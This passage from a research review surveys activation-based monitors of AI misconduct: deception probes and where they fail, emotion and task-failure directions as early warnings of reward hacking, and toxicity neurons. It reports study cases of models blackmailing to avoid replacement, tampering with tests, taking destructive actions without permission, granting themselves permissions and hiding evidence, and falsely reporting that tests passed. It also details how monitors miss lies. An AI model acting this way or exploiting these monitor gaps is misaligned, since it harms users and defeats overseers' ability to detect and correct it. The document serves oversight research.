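The detection rates also depended on an apparent mistake in setting the threshold. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the rates only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The monitor gives each reply the mean of its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those means over ordinary replies. The code instead took the 99th percentile of the individual token scores, pooled across all ordinary replies. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught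 on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

That drop means the correct threshold is higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. Perhaps long replies supplied most of the pooled tokens, so a few short replies with high averages hardly affected the percentile. The correction does not change the AUROCs.

### Lies the probes miss

The same recipe did much worse when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive replies. They also trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of the gap may come from quirks of each dataset, but it shows how much deception a probe trained on simple facts can miss.

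The probe's lowest AUROC was 0.374, on MASK questions about well-known facts. An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest replies tend to score as more deceptive than lies. In one of these scenarios, about Boeing, the prompt made truthfulness conflict with loyalty to the company. The model told the truth, but the probe flagged its reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned to treat honesty as deceptive when the role called for a lie.

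In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench, a harder and more varied test that covers several kinds of lie. They define lying as saying something the model believes is false. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes two of the benchmark's settings. In "harm-pressure choice", the model answers a multiple-choice question differently than it does under neutral conditions. In the "convincing game", it claims the opposite of what it normally says about itself. Cooney and colleagues report that probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings, as did a method that asks the model unrelated follow-up questions and looks for a pattern in its answers.

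A change in writing style can defeat a probe. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding examples in varied styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probes had not seen. This fix is more useful to someone building a deception probe than to someone reusing an existing one, because it requires retraining on labelled deception. Kumar also found that any single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, which is relevant to the geometry of these features.

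Probes trained on one kind of deception can do worse than chance at detecting another. In a 2026 test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one of three Apollo Research datasets had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset. On the other two datasets, the mean was 0.468, where chance is 0.5. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, which means they usually rated deceptive examples as less deceptive than honest ones.

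Reversing the sign of the score would have fixed those probes, but nobody could have known to do that without labelled examples of sandbagging. The difference in format may explain part of the reversal, since the role-play data were free dialogue and the sandbagging data were multiple-choice answers. The small models were also processing replies that Llama-3.3-70B had written, so the test doesn't show what happens inside the small models when they deceive someone themselves, and it gives little evidence about Llama-3.3-70B.

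Similar reversals occurred with larger models. In July 2026, EleutherAI, a research non-profit, entered a lie-detection contest that used models with 27 billion to 120 billion parameters. It later ran five of its linear probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset and was significantly reversed on at least one other.

On simpler lies, the method works across many models. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe of this type for each of 31 open models, the largest with a trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions it could answer, under 64 instructions that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The median *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies left unflagged, was 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. More capable models tended to get higher scores. This suggests that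 the probes' success isn't limited to Llama-3.3-70B, but lying about trivia on instruction is also the situation most like the probes' training.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, suggests that lie detectors other than linear probes can also fail to generalize. The researchers collected about 200,000 replies and labelled each as honest or a lie. In the lies, models contradicted themselves under pressure, denied abilities they had, agreed with users' errors or gave false reasons for an answer. The researchers fine-tuned the weights of Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie.

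Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training data. On other kinds, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking an untrained model. Combining more kinds of lie in training didn't close the gap.

The cases where detectors did transfer help explain why others failed. A detector trained on models denying that they could make ASCII art (pictures built from typed characters) did well on models playing chess badly on purpose, and both lies involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that superficial similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lies did. If a detector far more flexible than a linear probe learns the surface form of each setting, a single direction fitted to simple facts can easily do the same. Hopkins and colleagues note that they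 did not test methods that read internal representations, which might generalise better.

An average over several kinds of lie can hide a probe's failure on one of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes probes built for use during training. Their AUROC, pooled over two kinds of deceptive reply, was 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. At the threshold used, the probes caught only 9% and 2% of the models' spontaneous lies, respectively. The missed lies were subtle, so the paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, but subtle, spontaneous lies are the ones people most want a monitor to catch.

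### Uncertain labels

All these figures depend on someone being able to tell which replies are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that anyone can do this for *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. (Chughtai also worked on the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.) To label a reply as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that the field lacks examples for which anyone can establish both with confidence.

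Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex, as when a stick insect fools predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector of strategic deception might be correct not to flag these answers, but a test that labels every wrong answer as deception would count them as misses.

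It is also unclear whether a model that is role-playing is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK scenario in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini's reply began with "I snap to attention" and mixed stage directions with dialogue. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but it reads like an author writing a scene. The insider-trading test is ambiguous in the same way because its prompt tells the model to be a trading bot with an elaborate persona. A probe that scores well on that test may have detected a model playing a deceptive character rather than a model trying to deceive.

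A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" as a lie, but the model may have believed it. People who build deception datasets often infer a model's belief from one context and assume it holds in another, so this problem could affect many datasets.

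Even tests with factual answers have doubtful labels. To check Llama-3.3-70B's harm-pressure replies in Liars' Bench, Cooney and colleagues used a model that doesn't refuse harmful questions. Its results differed from the answer key for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. When Hopkins and colleagues had a language model review their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed.

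Errors of this size can make a good detector look poor. Suppose that 34% of the replies labelled as lies were really honest, and that all the other labels were right. A perfect lie detector would rank the real lies above every honest reply, but could only guess when comparing one honest reply with another. Its AUROC would be

0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.83

Bad labels can also make a poor detector look good. If every reply labeled a lie in a dataset is role-play and every honest reply is ordinary conversation, a detector that only recognizes role-play gets a perfect score.

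One way around the problem is to look for *known falsehoods*, statements that the model itself believes are false, rather than intent. Liars' Bench takes this approach, which suits truth directions well. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda agree that such cases are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and fiction remains a difficult case. The definition also covers replies that could hardly fool anyone. In an example from EleutherAI, a model explained that Ankara is in Turkey, announced that it would give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then wrote that Ankara is a city in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench counts the whole reply as deceptive.

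Researchers can also take labels from the model's written reasoning, where a plan to deceive is sometimes explicit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider this fairly safe for current models, but it labels any deception the reasoning doesn't mention as honest. A probe could then succeed by detecting talk of deception, and it wouldn't help with the cases that someone reading the reasoning can't catch. They argue that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple lies work on strategic deception, not that such probes will fail.

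Cooney and colleagues tried to produce lies that were better verified. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, and kept only the replies where the written reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. Some versions, for example, believe the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When one of them translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, so the belief affected its behaviour even when nobody asked about it.

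The balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe fell from 0.85 on instructed lies about trivia to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked the lies somewhat above the honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary chat barely separated the two. A language model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

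The kind of lie mattered at least as much as the training in causing this drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model keep the same secret about gender, the probe was again at chance. A different probe did much better on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. It reads the activations at the point where the model answers the question "did you lie?", and its training examples included that question. Its accuracy was also lower on the trained models, with a median of 0.65 across all of them.

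### Targeted instruction pairs

Natarajan and colleagues responded to the failures by changing the instructions used in training. They trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens, and found that the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the facts and 2.7% for the layer. This suggested that one generic contrast between an honest and a deceptive person was too narrow, and that different kinds of deception needed different probes.

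They therefore wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. In the concealment pair, one instruction asks the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the other asks it to hide how it knows things or leave out relevant context. The table gives the AUROC of the original generic pair and of the best targeted pair on five of the ten datasets.

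| Dataset | Generic pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The mean over all ten datasets rose from 0.689 to 0.797. The best pairs often made sense. For example, concealment worked best for sandbagging, and dishonesty under pressure worked best for lies about known facts.

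These gains are partly luck, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair for each dataset using the results on that same dataset. The smallest dataset has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. At that size, the AUROC of an uninformative probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the best of 16 independent uninformative probes would score about 0.64 on average. The actual probes were correlated and most of the datasets were larger, both of which reduce this effect. Still, someone who deploys a monitor has to choose the pair before seeing labelled examples of deception, so they should expect a smaller improvement.

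Cooney and colleagues found no overall gain from the targeted data across their 31 models. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original training data. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. These results are evidence against the hope that more varied instructions will yield one general deception probe. They don't fully test the original proposal, which was to match a separate probe to each kind of lie, because Cooney and colleagues trained a single probe on the varied data.

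Another approach is to keep the training data but discard the parts of the activations that seem specific to that data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method closed 78% of the gap to a purpose-built probe on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

### What a probe adds to a text monitor

A deception probe can be used alongside a language model that reads the transcripts, which most developers would already have. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed in 2025 to judge probes by how much they improve such a monitor. They compared monitors that read only the text with the same monitors combined with a probe. By this standard, a probe that is mediocre overall can still be useful if it catches lies that the text monitor misses.

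Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 lies and a probe catches 70. If those 70 are all among the 80, the probe catches no additional lies. If the two miss lies independently, the probe catches 14 of the remaining 20, for a total of 94. But the probe also raises false alarms. If each monitor flags a different 1% of honest replies, the pair flags 2%, so a fair test compares the pair with the text monitor alone at a threshold that also flags 2%.

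Natarajan and colleagues report that Parrack and colleagues found these probes often flagged innocent fiction and role-play as deceptive. A text monitor can usually recognise a story, so it could dismiss many of those flags, though this carries the same risk as any filter that discards fiction.

The lie-detection contest of July 2026 gives a rough idea of how much a model's internals add to text-only detection. EleutherAI's best text-only method reached a mean AUROC of 0.926. It had a small language model answer the user's question itself, list the claims in the suspect model's reply, and judge whether that reply was deceptive. A version that also used the suspect model's internals reached 0.945, but for one of the three models on the harder dataset the score fell from 0.923 to 0.905.

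Little of that gain can be credited to a deception direction. EleutherAI's main addition was to show the suspect model its own conversation, ask whether the reply was honest, and measure how strongly the model favoured "yes" or "no". EleutherAI also included one linear probe, trained on cases where a model told to lie either lied or stayed honest. But because its probes were unreliable on unfamiliar data, it used this one only when the transcript involved tools and the text monitor had found no factual claims to check.

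The text monitor performed well partly because it could draw on factual knowledge. EleutherAI showed this by taking 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model could answer, and pairing each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The wording gave no clue about which denials were lies, yet three language models detected the lies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a judge model could answer the question itself did better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much the same text, so whether one model can answer a question is a good guide to whether another can.

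Most deception tests use facts the judge already knows, which makes it hard for any probe to show an advantage over a text monitor. A probe is more useful when the judge doesn't know the facts, as when an agent misreports what it found in a private file. EleutherAI also notes that an agent on a long task may mislead by leaving things out, without making any clearly false claim. Neither a text monitor nor a truth direction would then have a false statement to detect.

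## Emotion and task-state directions reused as warnings of misconduct

A truth direction can only react to false statements, and a lot of misconduct doesn't involve any. A coding agent can wipe a database or tamper with a test without lying. Some researchers therefore look at the circumstances in which models misbehave. People cut corners when they are desperate or when a task keeps going wrong, and a model that learned from human writing may do the same. If so, a direction for desperation or failure could provide a warning before the model does anything wrong.

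### How Anthropic built the emotion vectors

The "desperate" direction that Anthropic tracked during coding belongs to a large set of emotion directions. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character felt each emotion. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or about 205,000 in all. The researchers read ten random stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories contained the intended emotion.

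For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, since the opening words might not show the emotion yet. Averaging over an emotion's 1,200 stories gave a mean activation m, from which they subtracted M, the mean across all the emotions:

v = m − M

This removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction.

The resulting vectors still reacted to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed their *principal components*, the directions along which these activations varied most. They took enough components to explain half of the variance and removed them from each vector:

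v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − …

Each u is a component of length 1. If neutral text varied mainly along (1, 0), for example, the vector (1.6, 1.2) would become (0, 1.2). This step made the scores less noisy from token to token but didn't change the main findings.

The emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, and the prompts differed only in the dose. When the dose was dangerous, the "afraid" vector was more active and the "calm" vector less active just before the model's reply.

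The 171 vectors are far from independent. The main axis of variation among them runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and explains 26% of the variance. The second roughly separates calm emotions from intense ones and explains 15%. A monitor that tracks fifty unpleasant emotions therefore provides far fewer than fifty independent pieces of evidence.

### Desperation, cheating and blackmail

In the coding session described at the start, Anthropic asked Claude to sum a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. Activation of the "desperate" vector peaked while Claude was considering a shortcut that worked only on the test inputs, and fell again once the tests passed.

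The vector showed a similar pattern in a blackmail test on an earlier, unreleased version of the model. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The vector was active while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It spiked when the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

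Both are single sessions, whereas the steering experiments covered many runs. Without steering, the early version chose blackmail 22% of the time across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on reward hacking in a set of impossible coding tasks.

Other emotions had more complicated effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. A monitor that counts every unpleasant emotion as a sign of danger would have scored that drop in nervousness as a lower risk.

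The best argument for reading activations here instead of text also comes from steering. When Anthropic added the "desperate" vector, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning looked calm and methodical. Weakening the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

In sessions without steering, the emotion often shows in the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a broken tool returned no output and the model made 847 attempts to get around the problem. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose gradually, but the model also wrote a code comment that began "This is getting desperate", which a keyword search would have found.

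### What an alarm can read from a passing signal

The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is processing or about to write. They mostly track the user's emotion during the user's message and the emotion of the reply once the reply starts. Anthropic tested this with eight prompts in which the two emotions should differ, such as an angry complaint that calls for a calm answer. Scores at the end of the user's message were barely correlated with scores at the colon just before the reply (r = 0.11). The scores at the colon predicted the emotion of the reply much better than the earlier scores did (r = 0.87 against 0.59).

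An alarm that monitors every token would go off in response to a distressed user or a pleading email. Monitoring only the tokens the model generates removes many of these false alarms, but not those caused by a desperate character in a story the model is writing.

A monitor can also miss misconduct because the emotion signal is short-lived. Anthropic found no evidence that the model keeps an emotional state of its own active from token to token, but the model can attend to earlier tokens where an emotion was active. An hour of failure could therefore still influence a decision made at a token where the "desperate" score is low.

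Averaging the scores over a moving window helps when pressure builds slowly, as in the broken-tool session, where Anthropic used a window of 2,000 tokens. It would help less in the blackmail case, because the decision came quickly.

Even a well-smoothed alarm would mostly flag honest failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the negative emotion the model expresses in deployment comes almost entirely from failing at tasks. Mythos Preview also sometimes got stuck trying to write one word and producing another. Across 40 examples, the vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked at the first mistake and stayed high until the model recovered, although it was not being dishonest. Such alarms can still help developers find badly framed training tasks, as they sometimes did for Anthropic.

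### Destructive actions and positive emotions

In Anthropic's internal coding sessions, an earlier version of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions that were hard to undo, without permission or against an explicit instruction. It deleted files the user had not asked it to delete, overwrote another developer's work, or changed a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis.

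Anthropic compared the model's activations just before destructive actions with those in similar sessions where the model stopped to think instead. On average, positive emotion vectors were higher before the destructive actions, while negative emotion vectors and vectors for careful personality traits, such as "perfectionist" and "analytical", were lower.

Steering experiments were consistent with these correlations. Anthropic cut real transcripts off just before the destructive action and had the model continue them many times. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" direction made the model deliberate less and do more damage, while adding directions for frustration, paranoia or the careful traits had the opposite effect. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions make the model act at once, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risks.

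An alarm triggered only by high negative emotion would miss these actions, and would tend to rank them as safer than the sessions in which the model stopped to think. Adding a second alarm for positive emotion is not an easy fix, because an agent whose work is going well probably scores high too. Anthropic's comparison doesn't settle this, because the harmless cases were all moments when the model paused to deliberate. The vectors may therefore indicate whether the model is about to think rather than whether it is about to do damage. Comparing the harmful actions with ordinary, successful commands would be more informative. It may also make sense to check these scores only when the agent is about to run a command that is hard to undo.

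Anthropic ran probes for emotions and other concepts on every transcript during most of Claude Mythos 5's post-training, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Surprisingly, the "feeling bored" probe flagged a coding session in which the model found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and didn't mention this in its report. Anthropic counted the session as reward hacking, although the task didn't forbid looking there.

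This one hit is weak evidence that the probe detects the behaviour. In a later test, Anthropic deliberately left solutions accessible, and Mythos 5.1 used them without disclosure 70.1% of the time. The rate for Mythos 5 was not significantly different. Even an unrelated probe will flag some examples of a behaviour that common.

Steering can also mislead people about what a high score means. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials while an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Anthropic found that subtracting this feature reduced the searching because the model used ordinary means to do the task. Strongly adding the feature also reduced the searching, because the model recognised the danger and refused. A high score on this feature could therefore accompany either a dangerous act or a refusal.

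### A direction for tasks that are going badly

If repeated failure is what leads to cheating, a direction for failure might be a better warning than one for an emotion. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) built such a direction for three open models (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B) from 1,774 short narratives about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano and tracking down a memory leak. The work went well in some narratives, while in others each fix broke something else or the same obstacle kept coming back. None involved cheating, and the instructions for writing them ruled out any mention of emotions or of how well the task was going.

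The direction is the average activation for the bad stories minus the average for the good ones, with components of neutral text removed as in Anthropic's method. To check it, the researchers showed the models a sentence giving the number of failed attempts and the length of the test run in seconds. The score rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise with the number of seconds.

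Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested the direction mainly on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict one another. The model can pass only by tampering with the tests, which its instructions forbid. They compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated with 48 in which it did not. Over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file, the average score in the cheating runs rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activation. In the other runs it rose by only 0.2%. The two groups' scores began to diverge about five turns before the cheating.

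The rise was much more useful than the level. Suppose one run climbs from 2 to 5 and then cheats, while another stays at 6 throughout and fails honestly. A fixed threshold that catches the first run also flags the second. This happened often with Qwen, where 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which the cheating runs cheated. The researchers therefore measured the change within each run:

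rise = average over the last 3 turns − average over the period 20 to 10 turns before the cheat

This separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. The score rose in 85% of the cheating runs.

A live monitor would probably do worse than this. In the runs with cheating, the researchers knew when it happened and measured the rise just before it. In the other runs, they measured the rise once, at the turn when cheating typically occurred. A live monitor would have to check every turn because the timing of any cheating isn't known in advance, and the extra checks add false alarms. It also needs about twenty turns of history, so it can't warn about early misconduct. That was no problem here because Qwen typically cheated at around turn 45.

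In the cheating runs, Qwen's score peaked just after the first edit, then fell to 0.8% over the last three turns, close to its level on solvable tasks. The honest failures ended at 5.6%. Someone who checked only the final scores would have concluded that the cheating runs had gone better than the honest failures.

The results were less consistent in the other models, as the table shows. For each test, it lists the largest reported reduction, except for Qwen, where stronger steering impaired the model.

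| Model and test | Score before cheating | Cheating rate after subtracting the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, impossible coding task | Rises (AUROC 0.77) | Fell from 97% to 39% |
| Gemma, impossible coding task | Rises, with a smaller gap | Fell from 42% to 20% |
| Gemma, business assignment | Separates only at the moment of cheating | 35% before, 32% after (not significant) |
| GPT-OSS, solvable problems with a forbidden shortcut | High in all failing runs, honest or not | Fell from 18.7% to 4.0% |

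In GPT-OSS, the direction distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so a cheating alarm based on it would also flag honest failures. The researchers suggest this may be because GPT-OSS keeps issuing commands with little reasoning in between, whereas Qwen reasons at length. In Gemma's business assignment, a reviewer kept rejecting the work, and cheating meant opening a competitor's finished version. In most of the cheating runs, Gemma opened it after at most one rejection, which left little time for pressure to build. The instructions also didn't clearly forbid opening it.

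Steering on Qwen gave the strongest evidence that the "going badly" direction affects cheating. On the task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the same amount of the "desperate" direction lowered the rate only to 64%, and subtracting a random direction had no effect. On another task, adding the "going badly" direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. In GPT-OSS, however, one of two random directions reduced cheating even more than the "going badly" direction did, to 1 run in 146. That random direction seems to have made the model reason for longer and solve more problems honestly, so the reduction from the "going badly" direction in GPT-OSS is poor evidence of an effect specific to that direction.

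The steering doses were also about ten times larger than the natural rise before cheating. The researchers conclude that natural variation along the direction probably explains only part of the cheating. With an even larger dose, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it instead repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. A model in that state could have a reassuringly low score while misleading its user.

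### Emotions or situations

Desperation came before cheating, while negative emotions seemed to protect against destructive actions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that these results make more sense if the emotion vectors track situations. Stories about desperation tend to involve people running out of options, so a vector extracted from them might respond to an agent with few options left, whether or not the model represents anything like an emotion. Stories about competent people who know what to do tend to be cheerful, which could explain why positive emotions came before decisive but destructive actions.

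Peiris supports this with a session in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an unprovable inequality. The "desperate" vector rose during the honest attempts, fell when the model settled for a trivial special case, and spiked when it doubted that this would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model presented a wrong final proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction with a wrong proof is easier to explain if the vectors track the situation of handing over finished work than if they track emotions. This argument is fairly weak, because people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The steering results are stronger evidence. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet both made the model more careful, perhaps because both suggest a situation that calls for care.

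*Breaking Bad* offers some evidence on both sides. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split their direction into a part that 53 emotion vectors could account for and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The emotional part made up 34% of the direction's squared length, even though the stories avoided emotional language. This fits Peiris's claim that emotions and situations overlap in the model. The rise in the emotional part before cheating had an AUROC of 0.80 and the rise in the remainder had 0.75, a gap that could easily be chance with 48 runs in each group. So there was useful information outside those emotion vectors. But subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting an equal amount of the remainder reduced it only to 70%. One would expect the reverse if emotions were just a weak proxy for the situation.

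Once someone has tested an alarm on a particular kind of misconduct, it hardly matters whether the direction tracks distress or a lack of options, since an AUROC of 0.77 is the same either way. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that Anthropic treats the function of emotions as categorising situations and shaping outputs, which is only part of what emotions do in living things, but a monitor needs only that part.

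The dispute matters more for misconduct that nobody has tested. In a few rare cases, Mythos Preview hid what it had done. In one, it gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code that deleted itself after running. In another, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. SAE features for manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active, but Anthropic reported no emotion scores for these episodes. Monitoring all 171 vectors would not help if the model represents concealment in a way that none of them capture.

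Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the same episodes. If their scores stayed flat while concealment features were active, emotion-based monitoring would have a serious gap. This would be more useful as a test of the monitor than of the theory, because the vectors could miss two episodes of concealment and still track emotions in other cases. Peiris also suggests checking whether SAE features for reward hacking become active before "desperate" rises. If they do, desperation probably doesn't start the cheating, and the "desperate" vector would give a later warning than the SAE features.

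### Signs that misconduct is likely and signs that it is happening

A rise in desperation is at best a *precursor*, a sign that misconduct has become more likely, whereas a *detector* responds to the misconduct itself. Goodfire's purpose-built probes are detectors because they were trained on examples of cheating. The truth directions in the previous section are also meant to be detectors, since they react to a false statement as the model makes it.

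*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that can flag reward hacking before the user sees any text. It gives earlier notice than a language model that waits for the finished answer, but it still detects reward hacking in progress rather than a precursor to it. In Qwen, by contrast, the "going badly" score rose several turns before the first edit to a test, when the model was still trying honest fixes.

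Detectors and precursors need different tests. A detector that flags an honest run has made a mistake, but a precursor that flags a run in which the model was under pressure and stayed honest may still be correct, just as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain isn't wrong because the day stays dry. A test of a precursor should measure how much more often misconduct follows a high score than a low one, and how long before the misconduct the high score appears. Knowing only that "desperate" rose in a session where the model cheated isn't enough to determine either.

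A precursor can also apply to a whole model instead of a single session. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked a score during training, using solutions that passed a flawed reward check but failed the true one, so the score was purpose-built for reward hacking. Versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time but had a high score went on to cheat 37% of the time later in training. Versions that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%. The score therefore gave a warning that the current cheating rate did not.

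Emotion and task-state directions need a similar comparison. The obvious alternative to the "going badly" direction is a count of failed submissions, which developers can get from the logs without reading activations. In Qwen, the direction probably adds information beyond that count, because honest and cheating runs both failed repeatedly on the same impossible task and still scored differently on the direction. But Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared its AUROC only with those of other internal directions, so it isn't clear how much it adds.

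A warning of misconduct also calls for a different response than detected misconduct does. Anthropic suggested examining the model's outputs more closely when desperation spikes, which does little harm if the model is behaving well. A developer could also pause the agent, check whether the task is possible, or offer it an acceptable way to report failure. Punishing the model for a high desperation score would make less sense, because it may only have failed at a difficult task so far.

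## Toxicity, persona and hedging features reused to detect misalignment

Emotion directions track how a character feels. Other features track what kind of speaker is producing the text, such as an abusive person, a villain, or someone who hedges every answer. If a model that turns harmful starts to write like one of these speakers, these features could reveal the change. The earliest work on such features studied single neurons that promote abusive language.

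### Toxicity neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, that produce toxic text. Besides the output vector that it adds to the model's running total, each neuron has an input vector k, which determines how strongly it fires. This strength is

m = σ(k·h)

where h is the activation that reaches the neuron and σ is a function that reduces negative values to nearly zero. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting just one of the vectors from the model's final activations lowered the average toxicity of its text from 0.453 to 0.305, as scored by an automated tool.

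Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Toxicity fell to 0.208. DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons' weights, but it made tiny adjustments throughout the model that together shifted h. This lowered k·h, so the neurons fired less. When the researchers multiplied the input vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, toxicity went back up to 0.458.

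A low score on these neurons is therefore weak reassurance. It suggests that the model isn't producing abuse at the moment, but the model still has the ability to do so.

The toxic neurons also explain little of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, set only the toxic neurons in four models to their levels after DPO. This achieved between 2.5% and 24% of that reduction. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. A little over half of them moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it. This doesn't rule out toxic neurons as detectors, because a neuron can track toxicity without causing much of it. But a change in behaviour may hardly show in the neurons named after that behaviour.

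### Safety neurons

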